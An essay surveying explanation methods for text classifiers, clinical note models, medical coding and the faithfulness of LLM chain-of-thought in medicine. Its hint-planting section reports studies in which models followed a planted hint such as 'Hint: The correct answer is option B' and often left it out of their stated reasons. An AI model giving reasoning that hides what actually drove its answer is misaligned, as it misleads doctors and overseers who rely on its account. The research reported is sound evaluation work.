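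*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found a serious flaw in scoring a word by comparing the classifier's original output with its average output over BERT's guesses for that word. In "hot air balloons", BERT guesses the missing "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. The average is then almost exactly the original output, so "hot" scores close to zero for every classifier, even one with randomised weights in its last layer. This affects many words, because BERT guessed the original word about half to two thirds of the time. A score of zero is defensible as a measure of what "hot" adds to the words around it, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used the word.

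The test that favoured the method was also biased, because it removed words in the same way the method did. Kim and colleagues judged explanations by replacing the top-scoring words with BERT's guesses and measuring how fast the output fell. Pham and colleagues confirmed that the method using BERT's guesses did best on this test, but when they deleted the words instead, it came last and the method using simple deletion did best.

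They also found that unnatural text matters less when only one word is missing. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, whereas LIME's copies, which lacked about half the words, lowered it by 16 to 26. Filling LIME's gaps with words predicted by BERT gave slightly better explanations as measured by the drop in accuracy when classifiers were retrained without the top-scoring words, but the explanations did not agree better with people's highlights.

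Replacing a word with a guess can make a long document inconsistent. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) points out that a replacement sometimes makes sense only if another part of the text changes too. For example, if "I defaulted twice" becomes "I defaulted once" but a later sentence still mentions "both defaults", the letter contradicts itself.

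Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, objected to unfamiliar inputs for a different reason. People expect a word's score to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a model is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher then scores each word by replacing it with a mask token (a placeholder for a hidden word). That token did not appear in this training, so the model's output for it depends partly on accidents such as the random values its weights started with. Every word's score is calculated using that output, so every score is partly arbitrary.

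One study compared five ways of removing words by measuring how much accuracy a model lost when the same random words were removed. The two that reduced accuracy least were hiding the words from attention and replacing them with a mask token. Averaging over a language model's guesses for the missing words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, possibly because a guess can add false evidence, such as "wonderful" where the review had "dreadful".

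Their remedy is to include texts with missing words in the training data. This reduced the loss of accuracy by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the ways of removing words. It lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average. But a bank cannot retrain an LLM that it rents from a supplier. A bank that can retrain its model must also put the new version into use, because an explanation of the new model doesn't account for the old one's decisions.

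### Is this a difference between text and tables?

Shapley values can give each word a single score for any model, additive or not, but a Shapley value is an average and may not predict what happens when a particular word is removed. If the invented pneumonia classifier outputs 0 for an empty text, "no" has a Shapley value of −2.26 and "pneumonia" has +1.74. They add up to −0.52, as they should. A reader who mentally deletes "no" would expect +1.74, but the classifier outputs +3 for "pneumonia" alone.

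LIME's defenders can argue that an explanation only has to hold near one text. The theorem covers all texts up to a certain length, so it doesn't rule out a good linear approximation when only a few words change. The experiments with the ten-word language are consistent with this. As LIME removes more words, the approximation becomes less reliable and the altered texts become stranger.

One score per column can also fail to describe a model trained on tables. Leemann and colleagues list boosting, the technique behind the XGBoost credit model in the LendingClub experiment, among the models that additive explanations suit, but this is true only if each tree uses a single column. If a tree uses more than one, the effect of a default can depend on income, and no single score describes that effect.

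Some newer models for tables are transformers, but the proof doesn't carry over to them, because it needs inputs of different lengths. If every row has n columns, a SLALOM can give all entries the same importance and each entry a value of n times its additive weight. Each entry's share is then 1/n, so the weighted average equals the sum of the additive weights. Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer can reproduce any SLALOM, so it can reproduce this additive model. The same reasoning applies to texts of one fixed length, including copies in which mask tokens replace words. The theorem therefore depends on the kind of model and on inputs that vary in length, not on the input being language. In practice it applies mainly to text, because letters vary in length and table rows usually don't.

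### Scores for combinations of words

Another solution is to score combinations as well as single words. In the loan letter, the separate effects were 0 for "not" and −0.30 for "missed", starting from 0.50. The pair's own score is what remains of 0.70 after subtracting the starting value and both separate effects: 0.70 − 0.50 − 0 + 0.30 = +0.50. A reader can see that "missed" on its own is bad for the applicant and that "not missed" is good.

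Scoring combinations of words is difficult because there are so many. A text of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. Earlier methods checked every combination and could handle only about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised this to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It runs the model on copies of the text with different words masked. The pattern of masks comes from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. This pattern makes it possible to identify which combinations changed the output.

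In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods score "never" and "fails" separately as positive, while SPEX identifies them as a pair. In a question-answering task with 128 sentences, SPEX picked out the three sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley to save five people. Here the trolley is heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error to both occurrences of "trolley". SPEX showed that these two words, together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the error, which suggests that it was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

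SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's outputs on masked copies, then extracts the important combinations from the trees. It predicted the model's outputs about 15 to 25 per cent more faithfully than the linear method they used for comparison.

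At the budgets Butler and colleagues tested, explaining a 300-word letter would still take about 5,000 to 20,000 runs of the model. A lender that scored 20 whole sentences instead would need about 170 to 700 runs, but the scores could not show the separate effects of "not" and "missed" within a sentence.

Neither method solves the removal problem. ProxySPEX masks half of the words on average, about as many as LIME deleted in the tests by Pham and colleagues. Both methods can also fail when the model's behaviour doesn't fit their assumptions, such as when a large combination matters but none of its parts do. Their results are hard to read, too. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms in two of their tasks to match the accuracy of the full set, while the CFPB doubts that an applicant benefits from more than four reasons.

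## Explaining a classifier that reads hospital notes

A doctor in an emergency department may have only moments to decide whether to act on an alert, while a refused applicant can study her notice for as long as she likes. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked six intensive care clinicians and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto what they would need from an explanation. The intensive care group discussed an imagined case in which a model warns of a cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected. The emergency group discussed one in which a model puts a patient who looks well in a high-risk category.

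### What clinicians ask for

The clinicians wanted explanations mainly to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They asked which features had driven the prediction for the patient in front of them, so they could compare these with their own judgement, especially when they disagreed with the model. One junior clinician would still use a number given without an explanation, but would give it less weight than one whose basis was clear.

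A list of important features is not enough if it doesn't affect what the clinician does next. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that highlighting a patient's age is useless when the next step is the same at every age, however much age affects the prediction. The clinicians thought that seeing similar past patients could help with a diagnosis, but not in an emergency, when there is too little time. Many worried about "alarm fatigue", and some suggested that a model should report a prediction only when its confidence is very high.

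The clinicians did not expect the model to be right every time. They would accept weaker performance in some situations if they knew the reason, such as the model having no access to part of the patient's history. Whether they kept using it would depend on how often its predictions matched what they saw at the bedside.

The sample was small and unusual: ten people from one hospital, most of whom already knew something about machine learning. The intensive-care model in the interviews used vital signs, not text. But the clinicians' requests were mostly about the decision they have to make, so there is little reason to think they would ask for less from a model that reads notes.

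*Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023), which concerns type 2 diabetes, supplements a prediction with knowledge from authoritative medical sources that the model did not use but a clinician would normally consider. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which the format of an explanation, such as a SHAP chart or a written account, changed clinicians' decisions, though not necessarily for the better.

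### Predicting how long a patient stays

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) tested LIME on hospital text. They took 467 discharge summaries of adults with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of anonymised hospital records. They trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to predict from the summary whether the patient had stayed in hospital longer than the group's median stay.

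Hospitals don't need this prediction, because doctors write the discharge summary when the patient leaves, and by then the length of stay is already known. The experiment is still a reasonable test of an explanation method on long, untidy notes full of abbreviations and numbers.

In the first of three demonstrations, Miok and colleagues ran LIME on 20 summaries and deleted the ten highest-scoring tokens from each, one at a time. The model's confidence usually fell sharply after one or two deletions and barely changed after three or four. Deleting random tokens had a weaker, more gradual effect. The researchers present this as a problem, because a reader who sees ten highlighted words may take all ten seriously. But the result also supports LIME, since the words it ranked highest did affect the output most. A hospital could show only those three or four words, which would suit doctors with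 little time.

In the second demonstration, the researchers examined the top ten words LIME picked from each of the 20 summaries, 200 tokens in all. The most frequent included underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". After the researchers filtered these out, the most frequent tokens were medical terms such as "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral". They show the frequencies in a chart but do not report what share of the 200 tokens was uninformative.

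The researchers conclude that LIME gives high scores to meaningless words. But those scores may be correct, because the model may have used those words. In MIMIC-IV, underscores replace names, dates and other details removed for privacy, so a summary of a long and eventful stay may well contain more of them. A model could learn to use the underscores, much as the newsgroup classifier learned to use "Posting". The word "no" can also be informative, since "no fever" and "fever" are opposites. The researchers do not report how accurate the model was, which makes it harder to tell a bad explanation from a bad model. If the model had learned little about medicine from its few hundred summaries, a faithful explanation would contain few medical terms.

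### Five hundred copies of one note

For the third demonstration, the researchers invented a short note about a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, hypertension and chronic kidney disease. She arrives with chest pain and shortness of breath, and the plan is to admit her for observation and give her nitroglycerin. LIME made 500 copies of the note with words removed. For 86 of them, or 17.2 per cent, the model put the probability of a long stay above 0.75. One copy, which scored 0.778, included the fragments "type diabetes", "chronic disease" and "presented with pain". Some of the 86 had only ten tokens left.

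Scores learned from such copies may not describe how the model treats real notes, for the reasons in the previous section. But the demonstration is weaker than it looks, because the researchers do not give the model's output for the intact note, so a reader can't tell whether 0.778 is surprising. If the intact note scored 0.80, a copy that still mentions diabetes, a chronic disease, pain and nitroglycerin might reasonably score almost as high. All 500 copies also come from a single note.

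Even the intact note was unlike anything in the training data. It describes a suspected heart problem in a few lines, whereas the model had learned from summaries of kidney-stone patients that ran to hundreds of tokens or more. The high scores may therefore come partly from the unfamiliar patient and not only from the missing words.

The model gave confident predictions about a heart patient although it was trained only on patients with kidney stones. This problem matters more to clinicians than broken grammar does, and a doctor could not detect it from LIME's list of influential words. The clinicians in Toronto wanted to know when a model falls short. A hospital would need a separate check for this, such as a rule limiting the model to patients with the diagnosis it was trained on.

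### How "chronic kidney disease" falls apart

In the broken copy, "chronic kidney disease" became "chronic disease", which could refer to many conditions. The scores also split the phrase into separate words. Suppose a model adds 0.24 to the probability of a long stay when all three words are present and nothing when any is missing. If LIME gives all combinations equal weight, the scores are as follows.

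| Unit | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| "chronic" | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| "kidney" | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| "disease" | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| The whole phrase as one unit | 0.24 | 0.24 |

LIME's scores are lower than SHAP's because each word changes the classifier's output only in the quarter of copies that contain the other two. As with the repeated defaults in the loan file, a single word with a score of 0.10, such as "pain", would rank above all three words.

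This problem is worse in notes about kidney stones. When LIME removes "kidney" from "chronic kidney disease", it also removes the word from "kidney stone". The score for "kidney" therefore combines the effect of a long-term illness that some of the patients have with that of the condition they all have.

Phrase-level attribution avoids the split because software first marks the medical terms in the note, and LIME then keeps or deletes each term as a whole. Concept-level attribution also groups different names for the same thing. It would treat "chronic kidney disease", "CKD" and "chronic renal disease" as one feature and remove them together, so repeated mentions would no longer hide one another's effect. Miok and colleagues recommend methods of this kind but did not test any. Concept-based explanations had earlier succeeded on beer reviews and news, not hospital notes.

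Both approaches can make the model look better than it is. If LIME is restricted to medical terms, its explanation can't show that the model relied on underscores. One remedy would be to treat all the remaining text as one extra feature. If that feature scored higher than any medical term, the doctor would know that the listed terms were not the main reason for the prediction. The software also has to keep "no fever" together, because deleting only "fever" leaves a "no" that the model may apply to the next word.

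Miok and colleagues describe LIME and SHAP as effective for tabular data, but they ran no model on such data. A natural comparison would have been a model for the same 467 patients that used the laboratory results and other structured data in MIMIC-IV. Broken phrases are specific to text, but unrealistic copies and explanations that change from one run to the next also occur with tables. The researchers list these changing explanations as a weakness, but they did not run LIME twice on the same note.

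### Highlighting the evidence for a diagnosis code

Highlighted words work much better for medical coding, another use of language software in hospitals. After a patient leaves, trained coders read the notes and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and statistics. The US version of its tenth edition has about 70,000 diagnosis codes. Classifiers can suggest codes, and a highlighted passage lets the coder check a suggestion without searching the whole record.

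Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, built an early system of this kind. For each code, an attention mechanism weights different parts of the summary, and the four-word passage with the highest weight serves as the explanation. One physician judged passages for 100 predicted codes without knowing which method had chosen them.

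| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 46 | 22 |
| Matching the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Weights of a word-count model | 41 | 18 |
| Neural network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The second method picks the passage most similar to the code's description, without using the classifier. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers left out codes for which it found no match (about 12 per cent of those in the test set). Even so, the physician rated its passages about as highly as those chosen using the model's attention. His ratings therefore measure plausibility and can't show that attention is faithful. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes the debate that followed, in which some researchers showed that attention can mislead readers about how a model reached its output.

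A better test needs passages that professionals have marked. *MDACE* (2023) provided the first public collection of hospital records in which professional coders had marked the evidence for each code. It covers only 302 admissions, because experts have to search long documents for very short passages. The documents average around 2,000 words and a marked passage about two tokens (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, *The Anatomy of Evidence*, 2025). Experts would have to mark passages again for every new code system or version.

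In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to train a model without these marks. They trained the model to give the same output with about 90 per cent of the tokens hidden, so that it would depend on fewer irrelevant words. To explain an output, they used a method they call AttInGrad, which multiplies each token's attention weight by a gradient-based score, so that a token ranks high only if both numbers are high.

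The table shows results on 61 discharge summaries, averaged over ten training runs. F1 combines precision (the share of tokens highlighted by the method that the coders had also marked) and recall (the share of tokens marked by the coders that the method also highlighted).

| Method | Trained on coders' marks | F1 (per cent) | Explanations with nothing highlighted (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | No | 36.6 | 21.1 |
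| Attention | Yes | 42.2 | 13.5 |
| AttInGrad with hidden tokens | No | 41.9 | 2.8 |

The new method matched the expensive one on F1 and far less often left the coder with no evidence to look at. But Beckh and colleagues note that such models still need some passages marked as evidence to set the score above which a token counts.

Edin and colleagues also found that attention often gave its highest weights to punctuation. They suspect that a transformer stores information about nearby words at the position of a comma or a bracket. That would explain odd highlights from attention, but not why LIME highlighted stopwords, because LIME deletes words from the input itself.

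On the same 61 summaries, Beckh and colleagues found that the best model highlighted at least one correct token for about 80 per cent of the evidence marked for the codes, but exact matches were much rarer. Some highlights were fragments, such as "pirin" from "aspirin", which software can fix by highlighting the whole word. Others were drugs, such as "acyclovir" for shingles. Doctors prescribe such drugs because of the diagnosis, so the drugs are a clue to the disease, but a coder should not rely on them.

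These tests include codes that the model missed but leave out codes that it wrongly suggested, because nobody had marked evidence for a wrong code. Coders most need help with these wrong suggestions, since a convincing passage beside one could lead a tired coder to accept it.

The newest systems use LLMs that write out the evidence before the code. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200,000 short passages paired with codes, many of which another LLM had extracted or written. The model then learned to find such passages in a full record from only 248 complete documents with marked evidence. On the *MDACE* records, its F1 for choosing the right codes was 57.2 per cent, compared with 47.0 for the same model trained on about 120,000 complete documents without evidence. Training took 22 hours instead of 252.

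Almost all the evidence the model wrote (98.9 per cent) appeared word for word in the record, so a coder can find it with a simple search. It overlapped with a passage marked by a coder in 74.5 per cent of cases, and the overlap was more than half in 54.2 per cent. These figures show that the passages are real and often the ones people would choose, but not that the model would have given a different code without them.

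### Why a passage can justify a code but not a prognosis

For coding, this uncertainty about faithfulness does less harm than it would elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues explain that coders translate what doctors have already written into standard codes rather than making new diagnoses. If the record states that the patient has hypertension, that sentence justifies the code for hypertension, however the model arrived at it. The coder can check the code against the passage. This is also why simple matching with the code's description did so well.

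Even here, highlighted passages have limits. In one *MDACE* record, the evidence marked for a history of smoking was "in the distant past", which can't be understood without the earlier words about smoking. A passage that mentions pneumonia isn't evidence of it if the word before the passage is "no". A highlighted passage can support a code that the model suggested, but it can't reveal a diagnosis that the model missed.

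A prognosis is different because no sentence in the record can establish it. Suppose a model predicts a long stay and highlights "chronic kidney disease". The doctor can confirm that the patient has the disease, but many patients with it go home quickly. To judge the prediction, she would need to know how much weight the model gave the disease, what else it counted for or against a long stay, and how often it is right about such patients. If the highlight is unfaithful, she is evaluating a reason the model never used, and she can't check the prediction against the record instead. Length of stay also depends on things a note may not mention, such as whether anyone can look after the patient at home.

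### What a model built on columns shows a doctor

Some of the clinicians' requests are easier to meet when a model reads columns instead of text. Mohammadi and colleagues describe RETAIN, a neural network that predicts heart failure from the diagnosis and drug codes recorded at a patient's past visits. One set of attention weights shows which visits mattered, and another which codes mattered within each visit. Its designers trained it on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients. It ranked patients by risk as well as a similar network without this structure (0.8705 against 0.8706, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

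The doctor sees whole medical concepts with dates attached, not isolated words or fragments such as "chronic" or "pirin". Laboratory values are even easier to interpret. In the heart-failure studies cited in the survey, SHAP usually ranked creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, as the strongest predictor of death. A doctor can compare a creatinine result with the normal range and with yesterday's result, or order another test, none of which is possible with a highlighted word such as "kidney".

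A gap in a note is invisible, unlike an empty cell in the loan applicant's row, which shows what the model lacked. The software may also add gaps. Miok and colleagues cut off every summary after 1,024 tokens, so their model never received the end of the longest ones. Highlighting would leave that part blank, and a doctor would assume that the model had processed it and gave it no weight.

Tables have limits, however. RETAIN's weights come from attention, so the doubts about whether attention is faithful apply to them too. A doctor can't tell from a high SHAP value for creatinine how certain the prediction is, or whether lowering the creatinine would help the patient. The columns also leave out information. In *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024) regard text as valuable because it complements the rest of the medical history.

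RETAIN's explanations are readable partly because they use diagnosis codes of the kind that human coders assign after reading notes. If a coder misread a note, RETAIN could give a doctor a clear reason that is wrong about the patient. If the hospital stored the supporting passage with each code, the doctor could trace the reason back to the original text.

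## A medical language model that explains its own answer

LIME gives a doctor a list of scored words, but an LLM that suggests a diagnosis can write a paragraph of reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) gives an example from a medical exam. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed great vessel at the heart, and her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy. Asked for the most likely finding, GPT-4o mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone. Its reasons included the facial features, the heart defect and DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause both as well as the low hormone level.

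A doctor can check each step of that argument against the record or a textbook. She may also assume the argument describes how the model reached its answer, but the quality of the argument is not evidence that it does.

### Why written reasons look like a record

An LLM writes one token at a time, so its reasons can influence its answer only if it writes them first. Even then, they may have no influence, because the model still has the whole question as input and might give the same answer without them. The written reasons are also not a list of the calculations behind each token, which involve billions of numbers.

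Written reasons also take only one run of the model, whereas LIME needs 5,000 by default. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that these reasons are persuasive because developers train LLMs to write coherent, helpful text and because LLMs tend to agree with their users. They also point out that asking for reasons can change the answer. A hospital that tests a model without explanations and then switches them on may therefore get different diagnoses from those it saw in testing.

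### Planting a hint

Researchers can test faithfulness by giving the model a known cause and checking whether the reasons mention it:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the written reasons mention the hint.

In one test from an influential 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues put the correct answer to every solved example in the prompt in the same position, which drew the models towards that position on a new question. The models' written reasoning often left out such influences and gave other grounds for the answer. Later tests covered reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which the share of cases where these models mentioned the hints they had relied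 on was often under 20 per cent.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tried the test on 100 medical exam questions. They used blunt hints like "Hint: The correct answer is option B."

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint (per cent) | Fall in accuracy (points) | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74 | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80 | 69 | 51 per cent |
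| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 74 | Almost never |

Following such a hint can be reasonable, since a user who writes it may well know the answer. Leaving the hint out of the stated reasons is harder to defend. Claude mentioned it about half the time and still followed it as often as the other models, but a doctor who reads that an answer rests on a hint can at least discount the answer. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed subtler mentions.

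They also repeated the 2023 test with the fixed answer position, and the position had almost no effect. When the usual position was wrong, the models chose it only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. The older results may therefore not apply to current models, although a plain hint can still influence their answers.

The wording of the hint affects the results too. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes six kinds of hint, including a professor's endorsement, an answer key hidden in the question's data and a claim that the model chose the suggested answer in an earlier conversation. More explicit wording may make models more likely to follow a hint and to mention it, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

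*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual conclusion and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might draw the model's attention to one diagnosis, and the model might then use the symptoms it cites to settle on that diagnosis. Its explanation would leave out the hint's influence, but the symptoms would still be among the actual reasons for its answer.

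An incomplete explanation can be enough to mislead a doctor. Hospital records contain many hints about the diagnosis, such as a referral letter that suggests pneumonia or an earlier colleague's diagnosis. If a model adopted that colleague's diagnosis but cited only the cough and the fever, the doctor would mistake a repeat of the first opinion for an independent second one.

### Cutting the reasoning or the evidence

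Other tests alter the reasoning and check whether the final answer changes. Mohammadi and colleagues describe how Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same when half the steps are missing, it probably didn't depend on them. Paraphrasing tests whether the answer depends on the exact wording rather than the meaning. The reasoning of larger models was less faithful than that of smaller ones, perhaps because larger models can more often produce the answer without intermediate steps.

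The two medical studies altered the question instead. Bolla and colleagues asked six models, most of them small, 150 exam questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3 per cent of the removals changed the answer. In the newborn's case, the answer changed when they removed the heart defect but not when they removed the facial features.

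Afolabi and colleagues had their three models quote a piece of the question for each reasoning step, then blanked out one quotation at a time. About 10 per cent of these deletions changed the answer. Each deletion removed the evidence that a step quoted, although the researchers describe this as removing reasoning steps.

Neither figure directly measures faithfulness. When several symptoms point to the same disease, a good doctor who used them all would also keep her diagnosis if one were removed. In the loan file, repeated mentions of the defaults hid one another's effect in the same way. Random variation has the opposite effect. When Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times without changing it, between 73 and 96 per cent of runs gave the same answer, depending on the model. Unless the deletion test avoided this randomness, some answers would have changed regardless of what the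 researchers removed.

These two effects could also explain the paper's most striking result. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 39.8 per cent of the time when the original answer was wrong and 21.2 per cent of the time when it was right. The paper suggests that models reach correct answers through shortcuts and then rationalise them. But a model is probably less certain when it is wrong, so its answer would change more easily after any deletion.

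Afolabi and colleagues similarly conclude that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them. But accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points, so the deletions spoiled more answers than they fixed. They compared rates in groups of very different sizes. GPT-5 got only 8 questions wrong at first, so correcting a few of them produced a high rate of improvement.

A hospital might want to check one LLM's reasons against another's. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time, but only 8.8 per cent of the concepts they cited overlapped. A single model's reasons also overlapped by only 3 to 14 per cent between runs, so the measure may count differences in wording as differences in reasoning.

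The hint tests are stronger evidence that written reasons can omit a real cause. They are consistent with the finding by Mayne and colleagues that self-explanations help an observer predict a model's answers, since reasons can be informative and still leave something out. None of these tests depends on the input being prose, because a researcher could just as easily plant a hint beside a table row.

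### Doctors given advice on text cases

A doctor might still make better decisions when a model gives imperfect reasons than when it gives none. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In a later trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. Neither trial tested the effect of the model's reasons separately from access to the model.

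Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested the effect of a model's suggestions separately from that of its reasoning. Twenty-eight physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from written admission records. They gave one diagnosis unaided, another after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, and a third after reading the model's reasoning. The suggestions significantly improved their scores, mainly among physicians who were not blood specialists. Reading the reasoning did not significantly improve the scores further.

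When the correct disease was missing from the list, physicians rarely improved, and reading the reasoning didn't help. This is weak evidence of harm, because a list without the right answer is unlikely to lead physicians to it. The physicians also read the reasoning only after they had seen the list and committed to a diagnosis, so it might have had more influence if they had read it first.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an LLM that cites sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 written questions, first alone and then with the LLM's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

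The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the LLM's answer, and this judgement went with large differences in what they did next:

| Situation | No source seemed to support the answer | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right: adopted the LLM's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, LLM wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

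Sources that appear to support an answer seem to persuade doctors whether or not the answer is right. But the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. Every physician saw sources, so the study can't show how they would have responded to the same wrong answers without any.

### Images and scores from tables

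*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from at least one scan as well as a short description. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without help or to see one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

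| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy (points) | Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 25 to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 (not significant) | 63 to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasons help physicians find and correct a model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, since radiologists who saw detailed reasons gave the wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost none.

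Part of the benefit probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step group had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4 was equally correct in every format, although there was one in a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness. Reasons may therefore help doctors accept good advice, but there is little evidence in this experiment that they help doctors reject bad advice.

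Other experiments show how strongly wrong advice can influence experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one that used only images, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. *AI Consilium* also summarises a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians read descriptions of patient cases. Systematically biased advice made them less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

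Explanations of advice based on tables usually have to translate scores into medical terms. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who decided on blood products for patients before surgery. They accepted the software's advice more often with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or the result plus SHAP values. Higher acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right.

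The wording may account for much of the explanation's appeal. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students trusted another method's explanations more than SHAP's, but the difference seemed to come mainly from a preference for text over charts. An LLM can turn any set of scores into text, so a hospital could use one to make even a poor explanation more appealing.

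Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026) built a prototype for predicting diabetes, described in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, makes the prediction from a table, and LIME scores how much each column contributed. An LLM with access to a medical reference collection can put these scores into plain language. The LLM also makes and explains its own prediction, but the system shows that explanation only if the two predictions match, which they did 82 per cent of the time. This filter could mislead a doctor, because the explanation is for the LLM's prediction, and the random forest may have made the same prediction because of other columns.

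### Reasons as arguments to check

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model works. An LLM could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. On this view, a doctor who has confirmed the newborn's heart defect and cleft palate has good grounds for testing the baby's parathyroid hormone, whether or not GPT-4o mini used those facts to reach its answer.

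This is a good answer when the doctor has time to check and the argument contains everything relevant. But she can check only the evidence she is given. Confirming the cough and the fever would not reveal that the model had copied its diagnosis from the referral letter, or that it had left out a test result that suggested a different diagnosis. Asking the model for the strongest evidence against its diagnosis would help, though that list could be incomplete too.

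Afolabi and colleagues worry more about persuasion, because a convincing explanation can lead patients and clinicians to trust a wrong answer. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained errors. The risk is probably greatest for patients. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate three LLMs' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians found clear differences in quality, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

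Herrewijnen and colleagues share this concern and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." This is hard to reconcile with their own proposal unless acting on an explanation means trusting it without checking. A doctor who has verified the evidence is acting on that evidence, but if she hasn't verified it, she is relying on the model, so it matters a great deal whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

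### The US test for decision-support software

US law is close to the first of these views. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To be excluded, software must support health professionals and must not analyse medical images. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that fails any part of this test is a regulated device, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

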